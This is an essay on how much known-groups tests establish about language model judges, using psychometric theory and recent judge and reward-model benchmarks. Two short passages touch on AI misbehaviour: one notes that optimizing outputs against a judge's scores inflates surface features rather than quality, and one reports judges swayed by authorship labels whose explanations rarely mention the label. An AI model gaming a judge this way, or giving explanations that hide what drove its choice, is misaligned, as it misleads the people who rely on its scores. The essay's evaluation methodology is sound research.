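# How much known-groups validation establishes for language model judges

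## Known-groups tests and language model judges

A known-groups test checks a measuring instrument by applying it to two or more groups that ought to differ on the quality being measured. The instrument passes if the groups' scores differ in the expected direction. Psychologists were using the method on attitude scales before the mid-twentieth century, and medical researchers still use it on questionnaires about pain, fatigue and quality of life.

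AI developers have since applied the method to language model judges, which are language models that score an output or pick the better of two. Suppose a company builds a system that drafts legal memos. Having lawyers read thousands of memos would be too expensive, so another language model grades them. To show that the grades measure quality, the company reports that its judge gives higher scores to memos by experienced lawyers than to memos by a model. This is a known-groups test, and passing it is real evidence that the grades measure quality. But the company will probably also use the judge to choose between two versions of its system that are almost equally good, or to train the next version, and it isn't obvious that the result supports either use.

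### What a judge takes in and returns

In the position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) use a general description of language model judges from a survey by Li and colleagues. A judge takes in the item to evaluate, the criteria, the type of evaluation (single item, pair or list) and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a result and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The judge can be one model, a jury of several models, or a model working with a person.

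A single-score judge rates one output on a scale. Bavaresco et al. (2025), who compared judges with human raters, give a sample instruction: rate from 1 to 5 how plausible it is that the last response belongs to the dialogue.

A pairwise judge receives two outputs for the same task and chooses one. A single choice orders the two outputs but doesn't measure how far apart they are, so anyone ranking systems has to collect many choices and count wins.

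A rubric judge also receives a rubric, a written list of criteria and points that it applies to the output. For a legal memo, the rubric might give two points for the right filing deadline, two for the controlling case and one for a clear recommendation. Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge*, a guide for developers who test language model applications, describes a judge of this kind that returns a pass or fail, a score and a reason.

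A judge passes a known-groups test with single scores if the expert memos have the higher average, and with pairwise choices if the expert memo wins well over half the time. With a rubric, the investigator can also see which criteria produced the gap between the groups. If most of the gap comes from one point for clear headings, the pass is much weaker evidence than the total score suggests.

### Construct, reliability and validity

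The company in the example wants to measure how good a memo is, which can't be observed directly the way a word count can. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the article that established the idea, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For language model judges, the construct is the quality of the work being judged, so it is an attribute of the work rather than of a person.

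Reliability and validity concern two kinds of error. Chehbouni and colleagues, following the political scientists Adcock and Collier, tie reliability to random error, the kind that makes a judge give the same memo a 6 today and an 8 tomorrow. A measure is valid when its scores accurately reflect the construct, and what threatens validity is systematic error. A rough way to write the score of one output is

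S = Q + B + E

where Q is the part that comes from quality, B is the part that comes from anything else with a stable effect on the judge, and E is noise. This is a simplification, since quality and the other influences may interact, but it keeps the terms apart. Small E means high reliability. A judge that always adds two points for bullet lists can have no noise at all and still be wrong about every memo with a bullet list in it.

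Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article that became a standard statement of the field's view, describes two ways a measure can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the measure leaves out part of the construct, as when a rubric for legal memos has no criterion for whether the advice would work. Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside the construct affects the scores, which is the B in the formula. Messick thought every assessment had both, so the practical question is how much of each.

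### Churchgoers and anxious patients

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate validation by group differences with L. L. Thurstone and E. J. Chave's questionnaire on attitude toward the church. Thurstone and Chave validated it by showing that church members and people who did not attend scored differently. Attendance is an imperfect sign of attitude, since some people go to please a spouse and some believers stay at home. So Cronbach and Meehl did not treat attendance as the right answer the scale should reproduce, but they held that failure to find a difference "would have seriously challenged the test".

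They also say that too close a match between score and group counts against the test, because members of the two groups should overlap in attitude and therefore in score. For example, makers of intelligence tests first select items that older children answer better than younger ones, but an item that correlated .95 with age in an elementary school would be suspect, presumably because it would measure little besides age. Similarly, if a judge places every expert memo above every model memo, the result is slightly worrying unless every expert memo really is better, because the judge may be responding to authorship.

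The formula shows why passing the test doesn't settle this question. Averaging over many outputs cancels most of the noise, so the gap between the two groups is roughly the difference in average Q plus the difference in average B. Either difference can make the gap positive. Surface features such as length and formatting are the obvious candidates for B.

Cronbach and Meehl use an imaginary case to show how a difference between groups can help support a claim about the construct a test measures. Test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. It also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and its average falls across four diagnosed groups in the order anxiety state, reactive depression,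 normal, psychopathic personality. That last finding is a fairly demanding known-groups result, because it requires predicting the order of four groups. But the evidence that rules out ambition is that X has negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims, where an ambition measure should show some. These correlations are at least as important to the anxiety interpretation as the group comparison.

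A failure is also ambiguous, though less so than a pass, because the groups may not have differed after all. Cronbach and Meehl make this point about correlations between two tests. When the expected correlation does not appear, either test or the theory of the construct may be at fault.

Hattie and Cooksey later devoted a 1984 paper in *Applied Psychological Measurement* to the method. They proposed as a criterion of validity that a test's scores differ between groups that should differ in theory, and outlined a procedure for assessing tests by it. An investigator has to know from theory or earlier research why the groups should differ before looking at any scores, because with enough groups to choose from, some pair will always differ.

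### Predictions fixed in advance

Health researchers have written rules for known-groups comparisons. COSMIN, an international initiative that sets standards for choosing health questionnaires, treats these comparisons as one kind of hypothesis test for construct validity. In *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010) report that a panel of 43 experts agreed that investigators should state before the study which group will score higher and by how much. The panel also agreed that hypotheses should leave out p-values, because a p-value depends on how many people took part. In the paper's example, people off work with low back pain are expected to report more pain-related disability than people who are working with it, and the investigator should preferably name the smallest difference between the groups that would matter.

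The rule about p-values is needed because a difference between groups can be statistically significant but small. The usual effect size for two groups, d, is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. With 1,000 expert memos and 1,000 model memos, a d of 0.1 is statistically significant (p is about 0.025). But if the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen expert memo outscores a randomly chosen model memo only 53 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when d is 2. If the only prediction was that experts score higher, the judge passes in both cases.

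In *Measuring carer quality of life in Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, for example, Carlton and Powell (2022) reviewed 32 questionnaires for people who look after someone with this muscle-wasting disease and specified the effect sizes they expected in comparisons between groups. They found mixed evidence for construct validity.

Later versions of the COSMIN rules cover studies whose investigators stated no hypotheses. *COSMIN Risk of Bias checklist for systematic reviews of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (Mokkink, de Vet and colleagues, 2017) notes that the group averages in such studies need not be biased, but the investigators' conclusions often are. It therefore asks reviewers to write their own hypotheses and test every study against the same set. It also asks whether each study adequately described its subgroups. Under the current threshold, set out in *COSMIN guideline for systematic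 reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024), at least 75 percent of the results should match the hypotheses.

These rules carry over easily to language models, though they weren't written for them. The memo company could predict that senior lawyers will outscore its model by at least d = 0.8, that senior lawyers will outscore trainees by less, and that changing the font will make no difference. "Experts score higher" is a single prediction that doesn't specify the size of the difference, and it would be weak evidence by COSMIN's standards.

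The 2024 guideline lists nine properties of a questionnaire, and hypothesis testing is only one of them. Measurement invariance, which for judges means that outputs of equal quality get the same distribution of scores whichever system produced them, has its own criterion. Measurement error has another, which is that the smallest change the questionnaire can detect must be smaller than the smallest change that matters to patients. Ranking two nearly equal systems requires evidence on measurement error, which is scarce even in medicine. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric properties of patient-reported outcome measures for health-related quality of life*, reviewed 26 studies of 14 questionnaires used with multiple myeloma patients. Hypothesis tests, including known-groups comparisons, were among the most common kinds of evidence, but formal evidence on measurement error was rare.

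### Interpretations and causes

Lee Cronbach argued in 1971 that investigators validate an interpretation of data from a particular procedure, so asking simply whether a judge is valid is the wrong question. Messick agrees that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions people take based on them, not to the test itself. Whether that meaning holds in another group or setting is an empirical question. Messick adds that each applied purpose may need specific evidence of the test's relevance and usefulness, in addition to the general evidence. On this view, the company's known-groups result supports interpreting the scores as measures of quality when the gap is as wide as the one between lawyers and its model. Using the scores to choose between two close versions needs a separate argument.

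Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this whole approach. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Their definition excludes interpretations and consequences. They complain that validity theory had come to focus on meaning and correlation instead of reference and causality.

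This is a stricter standard for a known-groups test, since a difference between groups is only a correlation between group membership and score. The first condition also raises a question about rubrics. In the 2010 paper, Mokkink and colleagues distinguish constructs that are reflected in a questionnaire's items from constructs that the items add up to. Stress is the second kind if a questionnaire measures it by asking about job loss, divorce and a death in the family, which don't have to occur together. The quality measured by a rubric for legal memos may also be the second kind. If quality is only the sum of a correct deadline, a relevant case and a clear recommendation, it is hard to say that quality causes the points.

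The two views differ less in practice than in theory. Under the causal view, an investigator checks whether the score changes when quality changes and everything else is held constant. But a judge could meet this condition and still be too noisy for the task at hand, so the investigator would still have to address Messick's question about use.

### Three designs for judges

Builders can run a known-groups test on a judge in several ways, and the reason for believing that the groups differ depends on the method.

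The memo example compares expert work with model work. The investigator labels each output by who produced it and assumes that experts do better work. This design resembles one of Messick's suggestions, which was to contrast how novices and experts solve problems in a field.

In the second design, the investigator damages good work, for example by deleting a step from a correct proof or changing a dose in a treatment plan, and checks whether the judge gives the damaged copy a lower score. Messick's parallel is the experiment in which knowledge scores should rise after instruction. This design comes closest to what Borsboom and colleagues ask for, because the investigator creates the difference in quality and leaves most of the text unchanged. However, it covers only the faults the investigator thought to introduce, which may be cruder than those competent systems make. Deleting a step also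 shortens the proof, so the judge may be responding to length.

The investigator can also compare a strong model with a weak one and check that the judge ranks the strong one higher. Large samples are easy to collect because both models can answer any number of questions. But "strong" and "weak" describe each model's overall performance, and a weak model sometimes gives the better answer to a particular question. The belief that one model is stronger also usually comes from other benchmarks, so the test is partly circular if judges scored those benchmarks.

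### Agreement with human ratings

The more common way to validate a judge is to check that it agrees with people. Chehbouni and colleagues find that early studies relied mainly on this method. Researchers took a benchmark with human ratings, had the judge rate the same outputs, and computed a correlation. Convergent validity is psychologists' term for this kind of agreement with another accepted measure of the same construct. Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that judges need careful validation of this sort before being used as evaluators.

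Many researchers use language model judges without validating them. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1 percent of papers used a judge before 2023. In 2025, 46 percent used a judge and 43 percent used human evaluation, but only 16 percent explicitly validated a judge against human evaluation.

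A known-groups test takes much less work than an agreement study because it needs only a label for each group, not a human rating for every output. It is also much coarser, since a judge could rank the expert memos randomly among themselves, do the same with the model memos, and still pass. An agreement study can catch this if the investigators measure agreement within each group. If they pool excellent and terrible outputs, the wide gap in quality can produce a high correlation by itself, making the study close to a known-groups test.

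Flaws in the human ratings also affect any measure of agreement with them. Chehbouni and colleagues examine SummEval, a benchmark of summaries that people scored for fluency and other criteria. The original raters compared five summaries at once on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies had language model judges score summaries in isolation or choose between pairs, sometimes on a scale up to 100, and sometimes with a different definition of fluency or none, so correlations between the judges' results and the human scores are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues find that judges agree with human ratings on overall quality, but that agreement falls sharply on fine-grained criteria, including fluency.

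Human ratings need not remain the standard. Cronbach and Meehl point out that Binet's intelligence scale was first accepted because it agreed with teachers, but by 1955 a psychologist would trust a child's score of 135 over three teachers who called the child stupid. They describe a similar change with the thermometer, which started as a stand-in for how hot things feel. Researchers might likewise come to trust a language model judge over its human raters. But the thermometer became the standard because it gave steady melting points, its readings had a nearly linear relation to gas pressure, and a theory of heat eventually supported it. That is much more evidence than one correlation or one difference between groups.

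### Three uses of a judge's scores

People use judges in at least three ways, and the formula S = Q + B + E shows how different these uses are.

One use of a judge is detecting large differences in Q, as when a developer wants to throw out useless answers or notice that a recent update broke the system. A judge with a fair amount of bias and noise can still detect differences this large. A known-groups test has the judge do nearly the same task.

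Another is ranking close competitors, meaning systems or outputs whose true difference in quality is small compared with the judge's errors. Most decisions about which model to release or buy probably involve close competitors. The gap in Q is smaller than in a known-groups test, but the gap in B may not be, so if the judge favors the weaker system's style, it can rank that system higher.

The last is scoring optimized outputs, which someone has selected, or trained a model to produce, because they score highly with the judge. A developer might generate a hundred drafts and keep the top one, or use the scores as the reward in training. Either procedure raises S through whichever of Q, B or E is easiest to increase. The original test included no optimized outputs, from either the lawyers or the model.

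## Whether the expert work is known to be better

The memo company gives each memo a provenance label, a quality label based only on who or what produced the memo, not on a blind reading. Thurstone and Chave took a similar, reasonable shortcut when they used church attendance, but the assumption that experts outperform language models has become much less safe.

### Two rubrics in FinProBench

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Alibaba Cloud for AI agents that write financial documents such as fund reports and equity research. Each of its 20 tasks comes with a document written by a practitioner in the relevant job. Four language model judges score that document alongside the work of three agents, Codex, Qoder and Claude Code. Wang and colleagues use the practitioner's document to check that the scoring works, so the benchmark contains a known-groups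 test.

They use two kinds of rubric. One, the task rubric, comes from the practitioner's own document. If a fund report lists volatility, drawdown, Sharpe ratio and beta, and the rubric gives one point for each, the practitioner automatically gets four points. An agent that reports three of those measures plus a more useful measure of risk gets three. Wang and colleagues say that a human win under this rubric is "close to tautological".

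They defend the task rubric as an internal consistency check, not as evidence that it separates good work from bad. This seems fair. If a document scored badly on criteria taken from it, either the criteria would be unclear or the judges would be missing things in a long text, and the builders would want to know. But a mediocre document would also do well on a rubric made from it, so a high score is not evidence that the document is good.

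The process for approving rubrics has a related problem. One check applies a rubric to a human expert's document and one or more model documents, which Wang and colleagues call "deliverables of known different quality". Rubrics that fail go back for revision. Wang and colleagues say the check tests for real gaps in quality and doesn't require any particular author to win. But if the only reason to think the human document is better is that an expert wrote it, revising the rubric until that document scores higher will favor criteria that humans happen to meet.

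For their main comparison they use a role-level rubric, which they build from other practitioners' documents of the same type. The pipeline keeps a standard if it appears in at least 60 percent of the documents analyzed. The results, out of 100, were:

| Source of the document | Mean score | 95% confidence interval | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human practitioner | 73.7 | 68.5 to 78.9 | 8 |
| Codex | 70.3 | 64.4 to 76.2 | 3 |
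| Qoder | 70.2 | 65.6 to 74.7 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 69.6 | 62.7 to 76.6 | 7 |

The practitioner could have lost under this rubric, so the result is more informative, but it is still weak. The practitioner won 8 of the 20 tasks, even with exact ties counted in the practitioner's favor, and an agent won the other 12. If all four contestants were equally good and the winner of each task were random, the practitioner would win eight or more tasks about 10 percent of the time.

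The confidence intervals overlap, and Wang and colleagues call the results "descriptive rankings rather than significance claims". A difference could still be significant despite the overlap, because all four contestants did the same tasks and a task-by-task comparison can be more precise. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the human lead over Codex would be significant only if their scores had a correlation above about 0.8 across tasks.

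Even a significant lead would be hard to interpret. The role-level rubric measures how closely a document follows what practitioners usually do, which only partly overlaps with quality. Humans led on structural completeness, data accuracy, compliance and presentation, while Qoder led on analytical depth and risk disclosure, so a reader who cared mostly about analysis might prefer Qoder's work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no independent practitioners annotated the documents. The human's 3.4-point lead over Codex could therefore reflect a small real advantage, a preference for human conventions, or chance.

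### Blind comparisons by professionals

Better evidence comes from professionals who read both versions without knowing which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience supplied the requests and the finished work. For 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled human and model work, spending over an hour on each comparison.

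The experts rated GPT-4o's work better than the professional's in 12.5 percent of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 39.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work rated at least as good as the professional's in 47.6 percent. So the same human documents were, as a group, clearly better than GPT-4o's but only slightly better, if at all, than Claude Opus 4.1's.

The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left style and content alone, so some graders may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Investigators can at least measure this problem. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on rare medical cases. The paper's clinician comparison was designed to measure both which report reviewers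 prefer and whether they can tell who wrote it.

The most recent GDPval figures with a human comparison seem to be from April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied against the professional in 84.9 percent of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.3 percent. If OpenAI still used blind expert graders, they judged the professional's work strictly better than GPT-5.5's in only about 15 percent of comparisons. The figures combine wins and ties, so they don't show how often GPT-5.5's work was strictly better.

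Later announcements compare models mainly with one another. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported Elo ratings, which rank contestants by their results against each other, on a variant called GDPval-AA v2. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 254 points above GPT-5.5, which implies a win rate of about 81 percent on the usual Elo scale. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't include GDPval in its result tables. The April figures probably understate how current models compare with professionals.

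Researchers have also begun to use judges in place of the experts. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compares AI work with the GDPval expert's work in blind pairs, which costs far less than an hour of a professional's time. But a win rate from a judge can't be used to establish that the expert work is better when validating that same judge, because relying on the win rate already assumes that the judge can recognize better work.

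### Which experts, and better at what

"Expert" covers a wide range of ability. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 questions about organic synthesis to five undergraduates, five PhD participants and eight models. The questions ask what to conclude or do next, given photographs and other laboratory evidence. PhD participants averaged 45.9 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7 percent and undergraduates averaged 31.0 percent. If the PhD participants are the human group, human work is expected to rank above model work, though the margin is only 2.2 points and the group has only five people. Seven of the eight models would be expected to rank above the undergraduates. Language model judges produced these scores, and one of them, GPT-5.5, was also among the models tested, although Li and colleagues did check the automated scores for Claude Opus 4.7 against experts.

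Which group of work is better can also depend on the criterion. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about AI-written reviews of papers at the AAAI-26 conference. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria and the human reviews on the other three, and all nine differences were statistically significant. Among committee members, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, but 49.4 percent agreed that it missed points a human would likely have caught. The questions identified the reviews as AI-written, so the comparison was not blind. Still, anyone building a judge for peer reviews would have to define "better" before treating the human reviews as the high-quality group.

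### When the expert's answer is wrong

In most professional work it is hard to prove that a model's answer is better than an expert's. Theoretical physics is an exception, because many problems have a definite answer that people can recheck. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems with solutions from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Each answer is a number or a short list of numbers, so the investigators could grade by comparing answers, without a language model judge.

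GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 49 of the 50 right. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they examined those answers and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the experts' corrected solution.

If an investigator had used the original solutions as the expert group in a known-groups test, the provenance labels for those problems would have been backwards, and a judge that correctly preferred Astra's answer would have lost points. A judge that used the expert solution as its reference answer would probably have wrongly preferred that solution and been scored as correct.

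Chandra and colleagues found these errors because the model and the expert disagreed, so a mistake that both made would not have prompted a check. Similar errors in expert legal memos could easily go unnoticed, because a memo has no single number to recheck.

### When the two groups are equally good

Suppose the company's lawyers and its model now write equally good memos. One judge picks the lawyer's memo in 70 percent of pairs, and another picks it in 50 percent. The first judge passes the known-groups test and the second fails, even though the second gave the result an accurate judge would give. Because the two groups of memos don't differ in average quality, the first judge's preference must come from B in S = Q + B + E.

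If the expert and model memos are equally good, an accurate judge would prefer the expert memos about half the time, and so would a judge that chose at random. The test therefore can't distinguish between them, and it ranks a judge biased toward the expert memos above both. If the model's memos are actually better, the situation is worse, because an accurate judge fails the test.

The judge's scores can't resolve this, so the company needs separate evidence about the memos, most obviously from lawyers who read them blind. That would work, but it would require much of the labor that the known-groups test was supposed to save. The company could instead compare the expert memos with those of a much weaker model, like GPT-4o in GDPval. It could then be fairly confident again that the expert memos are better, but the judge would have an easier task than the one the company cares about.

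A company that validated its judge on expert work and an old model's work can't assume that expert work is also better than a new model's. It has to establish this again for each model, though the earlier result is still evidence about the judge.

### Better on average or better in every pair

Even when experts are better on average, the model's work can be better in many individual pairs. Suppose the true quality of both sets of memos follows bell curves with equal spread, and the lawyers' average is 0.8 standard deviations higher. A randomly chosen memo by a lawyer is then better than a randomly chosen model memo about 71 percent of the time, and worse the other 29 percent.

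A perfect judge would therefore pick the lawyer's memo in 71 percent of random pairs. A judge that picked it in 95 percent would look more accurate if the company counted every choice of a lawyer as correct, but it would be getting many pairs wrong. If p is the share of pairs in which the expert's work really is better, and a judge is right with probability a in every pair, its agreement with the provenance labels is

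pa + (1 − p)(1 − a).

With p = 0.71, a judge that is right 80 percent of the time agrees with the labels in about 63 percent of pairs, while one that only recognizes human authorship agrees in all of them.

A company that reports that the judge correctly gives expert work a higher average score needs to assume only that expert work is better on average. If it reports the judge's agreement with the labels as accuracy, it must assume that the expert's work is better in every pair, or nearly every pair. That assumption is much stronger, and the GDPval results give little reason to believe it for recent models.

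Having a person read each pair blind helps, but doesn't make the labels certain. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that human experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders who flipped coins and never called ties would agree 50 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also took cases that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how serious the failures were. In 23 percent of these ratings, the new expert said GPT-5's work was better. Some of this disagreement probably reflects taste rather than error, but a single expert's choice is still an unreliable label for one pair. Several readings per pair would make the label more trustworthy.

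### Damaging good work on purpose

The usual way to ensure that one piece of work in each pair is better is to compare good work with a damaged copy, such as the same memo with the wrong filing deadline. The original is then better in every pair, provided that the edit did harm, which people could confirm for each edit. The original only has to be better than its damaged copy, so it doesn't need to be excellent or better than anything a model could write.

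Wang and colleagues include this kind of comparison when they check whether their rubrics separate the reference document from "deliberately degraded or materially lower-quality alternatives". But they also use ordinary model-written documents as alternatives. It would be better to report the two results separately, because the investigator knows that a damaged copy is worse than the reference document but only assumes that a model-written document is.

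A judge can look much better than it is if the inserted faults cover only some of the kinds found in real work. Suppose a judge detects 95 percent of wrong deadlines, 90 percent of missing cases and 20 percent of bad legal strategies. If an investigator inserts only the first two faults, in equal numbers, the judge will detect 92.5 percent of them. But if, among real memos with one fault each, 10 percent have a wrong deadline, 10 percent a missing case and 80 percent a bad strategy, the judge will detect only 34.5 percent of the faults. These numbers are invented, but any test with inserted faults has this problem, because the investigator chooses the mix.

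A list of errors that models really make would help an investigator choose which faults to insert into good work. In Chandra and colleagues' physics problems, Claude Opus 5.5 once took initial data from a relevant paper when the prompt had specified different data. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied formulas for five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem. In GDPval, Claude, Grok and Gemini lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Faults like these would be more realistic than a deleted paragraph, but the list would need updating as newer models make different errors.

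Another option is to damage the input so that a model writes a worse answer. Li and colleagues did something like this when they replaced the laboratory images with ones that didn't match the question. All eight models scored lower, and their average fell from 37.5 to 19.3 percent. Li and colleagues wanted to find out whether the models used the images, but the result is also modest evidence about the judges, since answers based on the wrong image should usually be worse. The same model writes both answers, so their style probably differs less than it would between a lawyer and a model. However, this method tests only one kind of fault, and the fault is a large one.

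Every damaged copy is worse than the expert's original, so damaged copies also can't test whether the judge recognizes work that is better than the expert's. A judge could catch every inserted fault and still mark down Astra's correct answers to problems the experts had gotten wrong.

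## What separates expert from model output besides quality

Suppose lawyers have read the company's memos blind and agreed that the expert memos are better than the model's, and the judge also scores the expert memos higher. The judge's scores may still not reflect quality, because the expert memos probably also differ from the model's in length, formatting and phrasing, and a judge that scored memos on those features alone could give the same result.

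### Two judges with the same result

A more specific version of S = Q + B + E makes the problem easy to calculate. Write a judge's score as

J = aq + bs + e

where q is an output's quality, s is a single number that sums up its surface features, and e is noise. The weights a and b describe how strongly the judge responds to each, so aq takes the place of Q, and bs the place of B. Within each group, let q and s vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and let expert memos average 2 points higher than model memos on both.

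One judge responds only to quality (a = 1, b = 0) and another only to surface features (a = 0, b = 1). The noise in both judges' scores also has a standard deviation of 1. The first judge scores expert memos 2 points higher than model memos on average. Its scores within each group have a variance of 2, half from quality and half from noise, so the difference in score between a random expert memo and a random model memo has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The average gap is therefore one standard deviation, and the expert memo scores higher 84 percent of the time.

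The second judge also ranks the expert memo higher 84 percent of the time, by the same calculation with s in place of q. Collecting more memos wouldn't distinguish the judges, because both would stay at 84 percent with narrower confidence intervals.

A judge that responds to both (a = 1, b = 1) prefers the expert memo about 95 percent of the time, more often than either of the other judges. So if the company tries several judges and keeps the one that most often prefers the expert memo, it may choose one that weights formatting heavily.

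If the company pools expert and model memos when it checks scores against quality ratings, the surface reader can still appear to track quality. With equal numbers of each, its scores correlate at about 0.41 with true quality, even though the correlation within each group is zero.

The two judges' results differ only when the surface features change. If the company edits the memos so that both groups have the same average s, the quality reader still picks the expert memo 84 percent of the time, but the surface reader's rate drops to 50 percent. If the expert memos are 2 points lower on s, the surface reader's rate drops to 16 percent.

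### How much a pass should change the odds

Suppose the company starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that its judge reads quality and that it reads surface features. A quality-reading judge would pass the known-groups test 95 percent of the time, and a surface-reading one 90 percent. (With a few hundred memos, both judges in the example above would pass almost every time, but these lower figures allow for an unlucky choice of memos.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that the judge reads quality after a pass is

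0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51.

The company has learned almost nothing about which kind of judge it has. Now suppose it matches the surface features of the two groups, so that a surface-reading judge would pass only 5 percent of the time. After a pass, the probability is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95.

How much a pass raises the probability depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 1.06 in the first case and 19 in the second. Repeating the unmatched test is a poor substitute for matching. Ten passes would raise the probability only to 63 percent, even if the results were independent given the kind of judge.

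Passing the unmatched test is still good evidence that the judge responds to some difference between the groups, but poor evidence that the difference is quality. Suppose
we add a third hypothesis, that the judge scores at random and passes 5 percent of the time, and give each hypothesis a prior probability of one third. A pass then lowers the probability of random scoring to under 3 percent, leaving 50 percent for a judge that responds to quality and 47 percent for one that responds to surface features.

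Real judges probably respond to both quality and surface features, and the starting odds needn't be even. But a company that already has good reasons to trust its judge will get little further support for that trust from an unmatched test.

### Length, formatting and visible authorship

Test sets for judges often pair a good answer from a strong model with a bad one from a weak model, and the two models usually write differently. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long answers, many of the preferred answers come from proprietary models, while the rejected ones come mostly from smaller models. Most answers of both kinds are 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, but short answers are noticeably more common among the rejected ones. A judge that favored long answers would therefore gain some accuracy from length alone.

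The same thing can happen with human work. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains pairs of answers for testing reward models, which are judges trained to return a number that developers can use to train other models. In 447 of the pairs, a human's reference solution to a math problem is set against an incorrect one from a model. These pairs carry extra weight so that math counts as much as code in the reasoning score. A judge that could tell human mathematical writing from a model's could get every one of them right by choosing the human's solution, without checking any steps.

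Some reward models did well on ordinary pairs and badly when appearances were misleading. Starling-RM-7B-alpha chose correctly in 98.0 percent of RewardBench's standard chat pairs, many of which compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's. It was correct on 45.6 percent of the harder chat pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Many of the harder pairs include a bad answer that looks good but responds to a different question. Others have answers of similar quality, so misleading appearances may not explain the whole drop.

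A more obvious clue is a label saying who wrote the text. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges compared pairs of answers with authorship labels, which the investigators then swapped. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 18 percentage points, and swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7 points. Overall, the judges favored answers labeled as written by experts, then humans, then language models, then unknown authors. Their explanations rarely mentioned the label.

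An 18-point change is too small to produce a large win rate by itself, but it could still decide a nearly even comparison. A company could easily leave such a label in by mistake, for example as a signature block or a firm's letterhead on a lawyer's memo.

### Provenance labels and validation power

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, examined how much of this problem exists in public test sets. They call a label provenance-inherited if it is a function of how the item came about. In symbols, item i has label y and production condition C, and

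yᵢ = g(Cᵢ).

The company's provenance labels fit this definition. They may be correct for every memo, but a program that can guess who wrote a memo can reproduce them without assessing the memo.

Chen and colleagues propose a measure called validation power, which is human agreement with the labels minus the agreement of the best predictor that reads only surface features, with both corrected for chance. Suppose lawyers who read the memos blind agree with the company's labels in 92 percent of pairs, and a program that reads only length and punctuation agrees in 90 percent. Ignoring the correction for chance, the validation power is 2 points, so a judge's agreement in 91 percent of pairs would mean very little. If the program agreed in only 55 percent, the same judge would look much better.

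The audit used three simple predictors. One reads only the number of words. Another reads ten statistics, including the numbers of line breaks and punctuation marks and the rate of hedging words such as "may" and "possibly". The last reads short sequences of characters, which can pick up habits of phrasing and also some content. Chen and colleagues trained each predictor on part of a label set and tested it on the rest. On the sets that consist of pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, the results were:

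| Label set | Basis of the labels | Pairs | Surface predictor correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Builders' choice of good and bad answer | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Builders' choice of good and bad answer | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Builders' choice of good and bad answer | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| Provenance-labeled set | How each answer was produced | 5,078 | 99.6% |

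The provenance-labeled set is a collection about scientific claims. Its authors overlap with the audit's, and they already knew that length easily predicts its labels. It is an extreme case, and the audit doesn't establish how common such cases are. But a judge that agreed with 95 percent of its labels would look excellent and still do worse than the surface predictor.

The public sets have this problem much less. A judge that agrees with 95 percent of RewardBench's labels must be using something these predictors don't measure, since they reach only 62.4 percent. This could be quality or a subtler feature of style, because Chen and colleagues deliberately kept the predictors simple. They report no rate of human agreement for the public sets, so the audit gives only one of the two numbers needed to calculate validation power.

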